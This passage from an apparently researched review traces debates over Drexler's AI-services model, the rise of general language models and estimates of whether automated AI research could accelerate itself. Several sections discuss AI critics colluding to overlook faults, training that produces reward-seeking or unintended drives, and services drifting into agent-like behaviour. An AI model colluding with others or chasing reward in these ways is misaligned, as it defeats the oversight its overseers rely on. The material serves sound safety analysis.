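This is a good answer to the claim that long projects need a single mind. It is less convincing as an answer to Ngo's point about convergence, because a company can pursue a goal for decades even if few of its employees care about that goal. Much then depends on who sets the coordinator's objectives and whether they can change them.

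### Shah on a general learning algorithm

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was more sympathetic. In a summary with the same title as Drexler's report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he explained why a service could be superhuman without being as dangerous as an AGI agent. A service with a bounded task would not make long-term plans, so it would have no reason to gather resources or protect itself unless doing so helped with the task before the task ended.

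In the discussion that followed, Shah considered what would happen if someone discovered a single learning algorithm that could master any task. Another participant argued that this would not turn the services into agents, since a translation service using the new algorithm would still only translate. Shah mostly agreed, but thought that if the algorithm came before the services, a general agent could capture all the economic benefits they would otherwise have provided. He predicted that somebody would then build one.

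Drexler doubted that there would be "a compelling advantage" in training one undifferentiated system to do tasks as different as conversation, driving and AI research. In 2017, researchers had difficulty transferring what a system learned even between similar video games.

He also cited a translation system from Google in which a managing component sent each piece of a sentence to a few of the system's thousands of small "expert" networks. The experts came to specialise in different aspects of language without anyone assigning their roles. The design allowed models to be more than 1,000 times larger with only a small loss of computational efficiency. But the experts were all parts of one model, so the example shows that specialisation can be efficient, but not that it will produce separate services that people can test and replace.

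Drexler's case is weakest on this point, and *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* later criticised him for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. His argument about goals is stronger, because a system can learn a very wide range of tasks without pursuing any aim of its own between them, and developers could use a general learner to produce bounded services. The discovery that Shah described would therefore weaken Drexler's prediction about specialisation much more than his claim that agents are optional.

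### Hanson on how lumpy services would be

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson had argued that a single project was unlikely to pull far ahead because innovation is rarely "lumpy" (concentrated in a few very large steps). In *How lumpy AI services?*, Hanson (2019) noted that Drexler was making a similar argument about tasks. Hanson compared the fear of a few all-powerful AGI agents to Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end with a few giant firms running everything.

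How finely AI work is divided is a separate question from whether innovation comes in large jumps or small steps. One company might discover a much better training method, keep it secret and soon control the best service of every kind, even though each service was bounded. Or innovation might be gradual, with dozens of companies selling equally good general-purpose agents. Drexler's argument is mainly about how finely AI can divide its work. He acknowledges that rapid progress with secret tools could concentrate AI capabilities in one organisation, and says that CAIS is compatible with this.

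The size of the services depends partly on how long it takes to pass work between them. Suppose a generalist takes 20 minutes for each of five steps, or 100 minutes in all. Five specialists take 12 minutes each, or 60 in all, but must hand the work over four times. They are faster if each handover takes less than 10 minutes. If the generalist improves to 13 minutes a step, its total falls to 65, and the specialists are faster only if each handover takes less than 75 seconds.

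Drexler has reason to expect easy handovers between AI systems, because software developers have decades of experience in making separate programs work together. His comparison with specialised human workers is less persuasive. People specialise partly because each profession takes years to learn, but an AI developer can train a model on many subjects at once and then copy it. Specialised AI might still be better or cheaper, but the human division of labour is only weak evidence for this.

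### Alexander on misuse and drift

Drexler and Alexander agree that services could do great harm if people misuse them. Alexander adds a concern from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, that it may be easier for AI to maximise something measurable, such as clicks or profits, than to give people something of real value. Services that did exactly what their users asked could then increase the power of whoever had the most measurable aims.

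Drexler gives a more extreme case in which someone releases a learning system on the internet with the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It could bet on a company's shares falling and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. His main remedy is to use other AI services for detection and defence. This could work if the defenders have systems at least as good as the attackers' and use them in time, but CAIS does not guarantee either. Defence would also do little about addictive entertainment and other harmful services that people choose for themselves.

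Alexander also asks whether services might turn into agents because agents are easier to train. Developers who wanted a system with good all-round judgement might let it learn in a simulated world, much as AlphaGo learned by playing against itself. This process might produce drives as well as skills, as evolution did in humans, and the developers might not notice the drives or might not mind them.

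Drexler expects researchers to train systems in this way, and to give them forms of curiosity and imagination. He replies that a system can learn human skills without acquiring human life goals. Developers could also use what it has learned to make a smaller system for one bounded task. This shows that a system can have broad skills without broad goals, but training might still produce both, because in a complex environment the systems that score best may be those that plan furthest ahead. No system in 2019 was capable enough to test this well.

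Finally, Alexander suspected that agents would be more effective, so companies would feel pressure to build them. He admitted that he did not understand why Drexler disagreed. Drexler's reason is that customers pay for results, and services could deliver any result that an AGI agent could. This is a reasonable answer about what services can do, but Gwern's economic argument was about the time lost waiting for human approval. A set of services could avoid that delay by running without approval, but the set as a whole might then start to behave like an agent.

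### Whether the whole could behave like an agent

Like the fifty copies of a model, a set of bounded services under an automated coordinator could pursue one objective for months, but Drexler denies that a group of capable systems must amount to one large agent. The opposite view often draws on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem shows that a system whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score. Drexler points out that this can be true of very limited systems, including one that never does anything. A group of systems also need not meet the conditions, even if each member does.

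A voting example shows how this can happen. Suppose three systems rank plans A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent. But if the systems vote on each pair of plans, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The group has no consistent ranking, so it cannot be maximising any single score.

A more practical danger is that the services might collude. For example, critics might agree to overlook faults in the work they are supposed to check. Drexler thinks designers can make this difficult by using many critics with different training and objectives, giving each one only the information it needs, and preventing it from remembering earlier cases. Collusion is also harder if one honest critic is enough to expose a fault.

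This protection depends heavily on how different the critics are. Suppose each of ten critics has an even chance of missing a dangerous fault. All ten will miss it about once in a thousand times if their errors are independent, but half the time if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot. General models would therefore affect Drexler's safety argument as well as his prediction about specialisation.

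Drexler expects harmful interactions between services to be common, sees no sharp line between agents and other systems, and calls for more research on when agent-like behaviour might emerge. He accepts that a large system of services would tend to preserve itself and acquire resources, as an economy does, because useful services attract money and stay in operation. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", a word for the way plants grow towards light, and argues that they do not amount to a will.

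The distinction matters because an economy has no overall plan to defend against interference. But an economy can still cause harm that nobody planned, as when fishing fleets destroy a fishery. An automated research group would also be more unified than an economy if it had one coordinator and one measure of success, such as a lower training loss. Drexler shows that a group of services does not have to become an agent, but he does not show how likely a particular design is to become one.

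### Observations that would distinguish services from agents

Since speed alone cannot decide between the two pictures, the following observations would be more informative:

1. Drexler expects broad ability to come mostly from combining separately developed systems. It would count against him if one general model beat specialised systems at their own tasks for a similar cost. Such a model would not have to be an agent, but it would make a general agent easier to build.
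2. If the services picture is right, improvements will pass through many tools and teams, and through successive fixed versions of models. In the agent picture, more of the improvement will come from a system that modifies itself or directs the design of its successor.
3. Companies could continue to give AI bounded tasks with fixed budgets and keep strategic decisions for people, even when AI gives better strategic advice than their staff. Handing AI open-ended objectives because human approval took too long would support Gwern's prediction over Drexler's.
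4. Stronger training should make a service waste less effort on anything outside its task. The agent picture would gain support if stronger training instead produced aims that persisted from one task to another, especially aims that the developers had not intended.
5. When many AI systems work together, independent critics should catch more errors, and the work should stop when the assigned task is complete. Critics that covered up one another's faults, or a group that kept pursuing an objective after its task had ended, would be evidence that the whole had become an agent even if its parts had not.

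## 2020 to 2024: general language models replace many specialised systems

Until the late 2010s, a company that wanted software to translate documents and answer questions about them usually built two systems, each with its own design and training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the shift to pretraining one network on large amounts of ordinary text and then fine-tuning it, which means continuing the training on examples of a single task. Researchers no longer had to design a new network for each task, but every task still needed thousands of labelled examples, and sometimes hundreds of thousands.

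OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced by Brown and colleagues, could perform tasks without fine-tuning. The user wrote a prompt describing the task, often with a few worked examples, and the model continued the text without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning.

### From building a system to writing an instruction

GPT-3's pretraining consisted only of predicting the next word in a huge collection of web pages, books and encyclopedia articles. Many skills improve these predictions. A model that can translate will better predict an English sentence that follows its French version, and a model that can add will better predict a page of sums. Some passages contain several examples of the same task in a row, and a model that can work out the task from the first few will better predict the next one. A prompt with worked examples draws on this ability. Brown and colleagues left open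 whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

In one test, GPT-3 had to supply the last word of a passage. It got 76% right without examples. Part of the difficulty was that the prompt didn't show that the sentence should end there, so GPT-3 also gave weight to words that would let the sentence continue. When the prompt included several example passages, each with a single blank at the end, it got 86%. GPT-3 probably had most of the necessary skill already, and the examples showed what kind of answer to give.

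On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests, Google's BERT-Large model averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per test, or 256 in all. If each example takes a minute to write, GPT-3's examples would take about four hours and BERT-Large's more than 2,000. GPT-3 was very expensive to train, but OpenAI could spread that cost over every task people used it for.

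GPT-3 was still much worse than the best fine-tuned system, which averaged 89.0. It was also uneven at translation. On a standard measure of similarity to human translations, it scored 39.2 from French into English, against 35.0 for the best purpose-trained system Brown and colleagues could find, though they doubted it was the best available. It scored 32.6 from English into French, against 45.6 for the best purpose-trained system. English made up 93% of GPT-3's training text, which may explain the difference between the two directions.

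### Two comparisons with purpose-built systems

GPT-4 closed most of the remaining gap. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared it with the best systems tuned for particular benchmarks, and GPT-4 scored higher on every benchmark but one. The exception was DROP, a reading test whose questions require steps such as counting or adding up numbers in a passage. The specialised system scored 88.4 and GPT-4 scored 80.9. GPT-3 had scored only 36.5 three years earlier, so the specialised system's lead was shrinking quickly.

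The second comparison was in medicine. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, tested GPT-4 on 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had extra training on medical questions, had scored 86.5%. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with a simple prompt. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, then put GPT-4 inside a program called Medprompt, which works as follows:

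1. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for a set of practice questions, and the program discards any reasoning that led to a wrong answer.
2. For each exam question, the program finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answers the exam question five times, with the choices in a different order each time, and the program takes the most common answer.

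This raised GPT-4's score to 90.2%. The method was not specific to medicine and gave a similar improvement in subjects such as law and accounting. GPT-4's own explanations also worked better in the prompt than clinicians' explanations, scoring 86.9% compared with 83.8% in a simpler version of the test.

Med-PaLM 2 was itself a general model, which Google had specialised by fine-tuning. Microsoft instead specialised GPT-4 by writing a program, Medprompt, around the unchanged model. Medprompt needed practice questions with known answers, not just an instruction. Nori and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-4 had seen some of the exam questions in training, and they warned that multiple-choice exams are a poor guide to medical practice.

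### How the comparison stands in 2025 and 2026

General models have continued to improve on medical exams, but specialised ones remain useful where cost matters. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested fourteen models, and the best scored 7.7 points above the human expert score of 87.0% on the same kind of licensing questions. Google's MedGemma 27B, a fairly small medical model, beat two larger general ones. The MedGemma paper, *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, reports that the most expensive model in its comparisons had 500 times the computing cost of the smallest MedGemma.

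Studies disagree on whether general models outperform specialised clinical tools. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, favoured the general models. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They had 149 physicians compare answers without knowing which system had written them. On accuracy, the win rate of OpenEvidence, a specialised tool, was 25 percentage points above its loss rate, while GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points below its loss rate.

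Both studies have weaknesses. OpenEvidence collected the data for the study it won, using questions from its own users, and only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the survey. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence accused the other team of an undisclosed conflict of interest, and that the team stood by its disclosures. It is unclear which kind of tool gives better medical answers. But OpenEvidence is also a language model, so even if it were better, that would support adapting language models rather than returning to the separate designs of the 2010s.

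Specialised designs have held up much better on data other than ordinary text. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed 186 papers and found that language models had not generally replaced specialised designs for data such as tables, networks, time series and protein structures. In one experiment, researchers removed the language model from three forecasting systems, which were then at least as accurate and needed as little as a thousandth of the computing time. Rezaee notes that language models often work best when they use specialised tools, which is close to what Drexler expected in 2019.

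A general model can still be a good starting point for specialised work. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a large general model that learned from essentially the same biology data as a specialised one. The general model scored 78.14 on a test about fluorescent proteins, while the specialised model scored 2.57. The general model was also larger, so its breadth may not explain the whole difference.

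### A general model used as a service

For tasks that people could express in text, general models removed much of the need for the development services central to Drexler's account. A hospital that wanted its discharge instructions in Vietnamese might no longer need to commission a translation system. It could write a one-paragraph prompt for a general model, though it would still have to test the results.

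General models also weakened Drexler's argument that skill at AI research would arrive before other skills. The training run that made GPT-4 better at programming also made it better at law and medicine, although developers could still use its programming ability in research first.

The way people used the new models, however, fitted Drexler's picture well. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, acted only when a user sent a request. The underlying model did not learn from the exchange or keep pursuing a goal after it had answered. One network could handle millions of unrelated requests without any goal that connected them. Shah had worried that a general learning algorithm would lead somebody to build a general agent, but companies first sold the new models as a service.

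Many language models use a mixture-of-experts design, as did the Google translation system that Drexler cited in 2019. A mixture-of-experts model is a single network. Its developers train all the experts together towards one objective, so the experts are not separate services of the kind Drexler described.

### Drexler's reassessment in 2023

In 2023 Drexler compared his 2019 report with the new language models. He concluded that the report's overall model still fitted well, although the technology was nothing like what he had expected.

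He kept the claim that AI can speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. His main example was using language models to produce training data for other language models. The claim has held up, since in 2026 Sarma and colleagues still found no disclosed system that designed its own successors.

Drexler also kept the distinction between learning and acting, and thought language models had strengthened it. Alexander had worried that a system might develop drives if it learned by acting in a simulated world, but GPT-4 acquired broad knowledge mainly by predicting text. Drexler found this reassuring because any later training by trial and error could focus on particular tasks. His argument became weaker in 2024, when developers greatly expanded trial-and-error training.

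Drexler revised his prediction that specialised systems would provide specialised services. He accepted that one general technology could provide many of them, and argued that general ability makes it easier to create systems for narrow roles. Med-PaLM 2 and *Intern-S1-Pro* support this. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) also supports it, finding that most models did worse as general agents than in set-ups designed for one kind of task, with average drops of 10% to 30%.

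Drexler also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, because language models had already combined many of the functions he had expected to be hard to fit into one system. The models could also play the part of an agent with dangerous goals if prompted to. He still saw no compelling reason to prefer a single general agent to a set of services, but he thought people would probably build one anyway.

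Drexler's proposal for independent critics is harder to defend if they are all language models with similar training. He replied that developers could make them different through fine-tuning and prompts. The study by Feng and colleagues partly tests this, because it also had models from three companies judge the medical answers. The models mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the models' judgements did not help, because the combined ranking barely correlated with the physicians'. Finding a dangerous fault is a different task from ranking medical answers, but the result suggests that using models from different companies does not make a panel reliable.

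### From chat model to agent

Developers first turned chat models into agents by adding a scaffold. Auto-GPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, did this with GPT-4. The model wrote an action, such as searching the web, and the program carried it out and added the result to the next prompt.

These early agents were unreliable on long tasks, largely because mistakes accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. If it finds and fixes four out of five of its mistakes, its success rate rises to 99% per step and 82% for the whole task. A scaffold can give a model the chance to check its work, but the benefit depends on how well the model checks.

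Reinforcement learning improved this ability. The model makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic test scores the results, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Because the score applies to the whole attempt, the model can learn habits that only help many steps later, such as testing a program before submitting it.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes this change across three models from late 2024. The o1-preview model relied on an outside scaffold to fix faults in real software, because OpenAI had not trained it to run code or edit files. The full o1 had learned to use tools and could run and correct its own code while working on an answer. An early version of o3, which had much more training, scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1 on the software problems.

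OpenAI's general model o3 outscored a specialised version of o1 on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI had given o1 extra training on programming and built a selection procedure around it. The system wrote 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, and chose 50 to submit. It scored 213 points. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems without this procedure, and o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model often wrote a slow but simple solution and used it to check a faster one, though nobody had programmed it to do so.

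Because o3 had more training, the result does not show that specialisation had stopped being useful. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a model whose contest score rose from 130 to 291 with specialised training. Five rounds of correcting its own solutions raised the score to 468, above that contest's gold threshold. But o3 carried out on its own a strategy that people had previously built into the program around the model.

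By the end of 2024, one model could answer a single question or choose its own steps through a long problem. Its goal in the programming contest was still bounded, because it had nothing more to do after submitting its solutions. However, this kind of training can encourage reward-seeking, in which a model pursues a high score instead of what its users want.

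## 2020 to 2025: models of whether progress feeds on itself

A model that can work through a long programming problem can also do some AI research. This accelerates progress only if the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had described these opposing effects in general terms, and between 2020 and 2025 several researchers tried to quantify them.

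These models used an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises an economy's productivity. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used a version of it to measure how much harder it was becoming to find new ideas. The equation also gives a condition under which AI research would speed itself up.

### The condition for acceleration

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson give a simple example of research getting harder faster than the AI workforce grows. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the AI needs half as much computing power, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, and the one after that takes eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so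 progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

If the doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, research still gets harder, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, every doubling takes 2 months, which is the dividing line between progress that speeds up and progress that slows down.

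The equation expresses this more generally. Let S be the level of software, meaning how much useful work AI can do on a given stock of chips, and let L be the amount of research labour:

Growth rate of S = c × L^λ × S^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate work or wait for one another. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers improve software at half the rate once it has doubled. The returns to research, r, are λ/β.

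While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it on fixed chips, L rises in proportion to S, because software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour. Replacing L with S gives:

Growth rate of S = c × S^(λ−β)

This rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β, which means r is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, software keeps growing at the same exponential rate. If r is below 1, software still improves, but more and more slowly.

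Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. If r is 1.2, the next two take about 5.3 and 4.8 months. If r is 0.8, they take about 7.1 and 8.5 months. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take a little over three years in the first case and more than twelve in the second.

At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink steadily, and an endless series of them adds up to only about 55 months. Taken literally, the equation gives infinitely good software after that time. But a fixed set of chips can do only so much, so any realistic version needs a ceiling, with r falling below 1 as software approaches it. If r starts above 1, progress therefore accelerates for a while, and how long depends partly on the distance to the ceiling.

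Even if r is below 1, automation could cause a large jump in the speed of progress, though progress wouldn't keep accelerating. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is 0.7 and automation has already cut the first doubling of software to one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about thirtyfold in under a year, which they think is roughly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress from software and hardware together.

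The threshold of 1 also applies only when the stock of chips is fixed. If that stock grows too, research labour rises faster than software does, and progress can accelerate at a lower r. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* therefore describes the conditions for runaway growth from software alone as considerably stricter than those for software and hardware combined.

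### Measuring r

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model of AI takeoff, the transition to very rapid progress. It covered chip research and rising spending on chips, as well as software. It also allowed for partial automation, which can matter a great deal. If AI does 95% of research tasks, for example, people can concentrate on the other 5%, which then get 20 times as much human effort.

Davidson estimated r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency grows by 20% a year and effort by 10%, r is 2. This method works well if both have grown at steady rates for a long time. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) showed that it can be far off if they haven't.

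Erdil and colleagues got their best data from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform, which gives a daily record of research effort. The developers also measure how much stronger each version plays, and the researchers converted those gains into computing time saved. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so simply dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.4.

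Erdil and colleagues then fitted the full growth equation, allowing for random fluctuations and sudden jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a small neural network. They estimated r at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The better method lowered the estimate from well above the threshold of 1 to just below it, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a value above the threshold.

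For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which they compared with the number of people publishing papers in the field. For each, they started with a wide range of possible values for r and used this average to narrow it. The table below gives their central estimates, with the American economy for comparison.

| Field | What improved | Pace of improvement | Estimate of r |
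|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | Productivity | 1.4% a year | 0.25 |
| Computer chess | Computing time needed for a given strength of play | 55% a year | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | Efficiency of solving optimisation problems | Doubled every 6.3 years | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Computation needed for training | Doubled every 9 months | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Data needed for training | Doubled every 11 months | 1.6 |
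| Boolean satisfiability | Efficiency of solving logic problems | Doubled every 2 years | 3.5 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to modern AI research, but its estimate has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate is also based on the compute needed to train a system, while the relevant quantity in the growth equation is the compute needed to run one, which determines how many automated researchers the available chips can support. These two compute requirements can fall at different rates.

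The estimate of r also depends on who is counted as a researcher. In a young field, the number of specialists often grows much faster than the number of people doing related work, so counting only the specialists makes research effort seem to grow faster and lowers the estimate.

Even long data series may not show whether research effort drives progress. Erdil and colleagues had 67 years of data on the American economy, but research effort and productivity rose so closely together that the data were worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. They could not rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. The chess data did show an effect, though the evidence was weaker than they would have liked.

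Computing power also grew throughout these periods, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have depended on it. Epoch AI, where all three researchers worked, concluded that the estimates were consistent with a software intelligence explosion but were not strong evidence for one.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

Eth and Davidson thought the measured values left out much of what makes AI better at research. Fine-tuning, scaffolds and other improvements made after the main training run add to the gains from better training, and might double r. New abilities, which matter more to users than doing old tasks cheaply, might double it again. Their best guess for r was 1 to 4, which they lowered to 0.5 to 2 because the number of chips would be fixed. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if people did not intervene to prevent it.

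In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, made the adjustments one at a time:

1. They started from the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition.
2. They doubled it to 2.8, because a developer can use more efficient training to make a more capable model instead of a cheaper one.
3. They raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run.
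4. They lowered it to 3, because researchers would no longer get more computing power for experiments each year.
5. They lowered it to 1.7, because some past gains came from finding algorithms that suited ever larger amounts of hardware. OpenAI had measured progress at a fixed level of performance, which partly corrects for this, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months instead of every 9.
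6. They lowered it to 1.2, because researchers would already have made many of the easier improvements by the time AI could do all the research.

They used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around this central value. The adjustments first nearly triple the original estimate and then cut the result by more than two-thirds, so a modest change to any one of them could move r across the threshold. The second adjustment, for example, is a compromise between a factor of about 1.7 from small machine learning experiments and one of about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 and leaving the other steps in proportion would lower the final value to about 1.

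### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen once a company had AI that could do all its research. They defined this AI as having the same effect as replacing every researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour would rise 900-fold, with no change in the company's chips.

Their version of the growth equation gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. Because compute is fixed and parallel researchers get in one another's way, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.23 times as fast (2^0.3). The exponent, which they call p, is λ multiplied by labour's weight of one-half. Their r includes the same weight, so progress still accelerates only if r is above 1.

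The simulation has four main inputs:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The equation gives an initial speed-up of about 15. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies this by 5.5. Five AI researchers were also surveyed, and their average answer implied a speed-up of 10 when they were asked about the total effect and 28 when they were asked about each source of improvement separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious middle value of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have sped up research and found some of the easier improvements.

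The distance to the limits is much more of a guess. They assume that training the first such AI takes 10^28 calculations, compared with perhaps 10^24 for everything a human brain does in its first 30 years. Matching the efficiency of human learning would then be a 10,000-fold improvement. They think AI could improve much further, because people learn from little data, much of it irrelevant to their work, with a brain that evolved under tight physical constraints. They allow for a total improvement of between 10^6 and 10^16 times. In the simulation, r falls steadily with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

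After running the simulation many times with inputs drawn from these ranges, they estimated a probability of about 60% that AI would make at least three years' worth of progress within one year, and about 20% that it would make at least ten years' worth. A "year's worth" means a year of progress from chips and software together at the recent rate. Since they attribute half of that progress to software, software would have to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years' worth in one year on its own.

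The first of these probabilities depends much more on the initial speed-up than on feedback. The simulation draws the speed-up evenly on a logarithmic scale between 2 and 32, so it is at least 6 about 60% of the time. If software kept improving at its new speed without accelerating further, the chance of three years' progress in one year would still be about 60%. With feedback, the pace rises in some runs and falls in others, and these effects roughly cancel out over a single year.

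At the middle values the feedback is also quite weak. The first few doublings of software each take only about 3% less time than the one before, and r falls below 1 after software has gone through a sixth of the doublings between its starting point and its limit. A stronger explosion requires a higher r. At r = 2.5, which is close to the middle of the cases where r is above 1, the pace of progress doubles after every five or six doublings of software.

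Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI takes over research gradually during five years of growth in computing power. Because this version begins earlier, they started it with a higher r and more room for improvement. The chance of three years' progress in one year stayed at about 60%, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%. They call their work a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

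### The time it takes to train a new model

Even very fast researchers might have to wait for each new model to finish training. If every training run takes two months, a company can produce only six generations a year, however quickly its AI finds better algorithms. Progress could then accelerate only if the improvement from each generation to the next kept getting larger.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms can also shorten training. If researchers made training 30 times as efficient, a company could use part of the gain to finish the next run in a third of the time, and the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more capable. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before, an endless series of runs would take eight months in total. If each takes 90% as long, the total would be 20 months. Companies could also improve AI between runs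 through better scaffolds, better prompts and short periods of fine-tuning.

Retraining weakens the feedback because software gains used to shorten training can't also make AI more capable. Davidson and Houlden assume that training time has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, which uses up one doubling of software each time. If the pace would otherwise double after five software doublings, it doubles after six instead. This adjustment hardly changed the probabilities in their simulation.

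That supports the reply less than it may seem to, because they had already allowed for training time when they chose the initial speed-up, and their forecast for the first year depends mainly on that choice. The reply also requires training runs to keep getting shorter while r stays above 1, and Eth and Davidson acknowledge that both may not be possible. They expect retraining to delay an explosion more than prevent it. Davidson's earlier calculation suggested that retraining would make the period between full automation and strongly superhuman AI up to three times as long.

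### An estimate from OpenAI's growth

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models in two ways. The first used the number of published papers, as the earlier work had, and gave a central value above 1. The second used OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power from 2022 to 2025.

Over this period, OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year (1.3 in natural logarithms) and its staff about 2.3-fold (0.85), while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled each year (1.1). Ho and Whitfill gave computing power two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, based on computing power's estimated share of research spending, so total research effort grew at a logarithmic rate of about 1.15. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gives an r of about 0.96.

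This figure assumes that labour and computing power grow together. In a software intelligence explosion only labour grows, and it has a third of the weight, so r falls to about 0.3. The same correction brought all their other estimates below 1 as well.

Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller correction for fixed experiment compute, from 4 to 3. If they had divided by three instead and kept their later adjustments in proportion, their final r would have been about 0.5 rather than 1.2. They therefore disagree with Ho and Whitfill largely about how much researchers can achieve without more computing power, which became a central dispute in 2025 and 2026.

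The OpenAI estimate could also be too low. The company benefits from research done elsewhere, and academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI has. Counting academic research would lower the estimated growth rate of research effort and raise r. The estimate also assumes that efficiency has improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped up the improvement.

Ho and Whitfill had broader doubts about using the growth equation. Economists developed it for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, whereas full automation could increase research labour several hundredfold almost at once. The equation has no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress immediately. In practice, researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

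It also treats better researchers as equivalent to more researchers, but no number of copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would make a good research team. If greater intelligence is worth much more than greater numbers, the true r could be higher than the estimates. Ho and Whitfill proposed testing such assumptions directly, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much progress they make.

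A January 2026 essay, *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, still treated r as the key variable and looked for events that would indicate a value above 1. In the discussion of the essay, one participant argued that estimates based on human researchers would be most useful early in a takeoff, when AI might still work much like a large human workforce under human managers. Later, AI could work so differently that data on human researchers would be a poor guide. Partial automation should provide more direct evidence before then.

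### What counts as a researcher

The growth equation applies equally to agents and services, because it treats research labour, L, as a single quantity. In Eth and Davidson's example, each paper-writing AI can do every part of a researcher's job, but this is a simplification, and the condition on r does not depend on it. Davidson and Houlden's simulation uses 30 fast copies as a unit of measurement, so an AI of any design meets their definition if it speeds up research as much as those copies would. They also represent the AI's capability as one number, so the simulation cannot distinguish a system with lasting goals from one that stops after each task.

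The form of AI could still affect the inputs. A design that let many systems work together without duplicating effort would raise λ and so speed up research more. Eth and Davidson expect automated researchers to coordinate better than people do, because they can copy themselves and share databases. Davidson and Houlden knew of no good evidence about the value of λ, and used 0.6 without distinguishing between designs.

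## 2025 to 2026: whether computing power limits automated research

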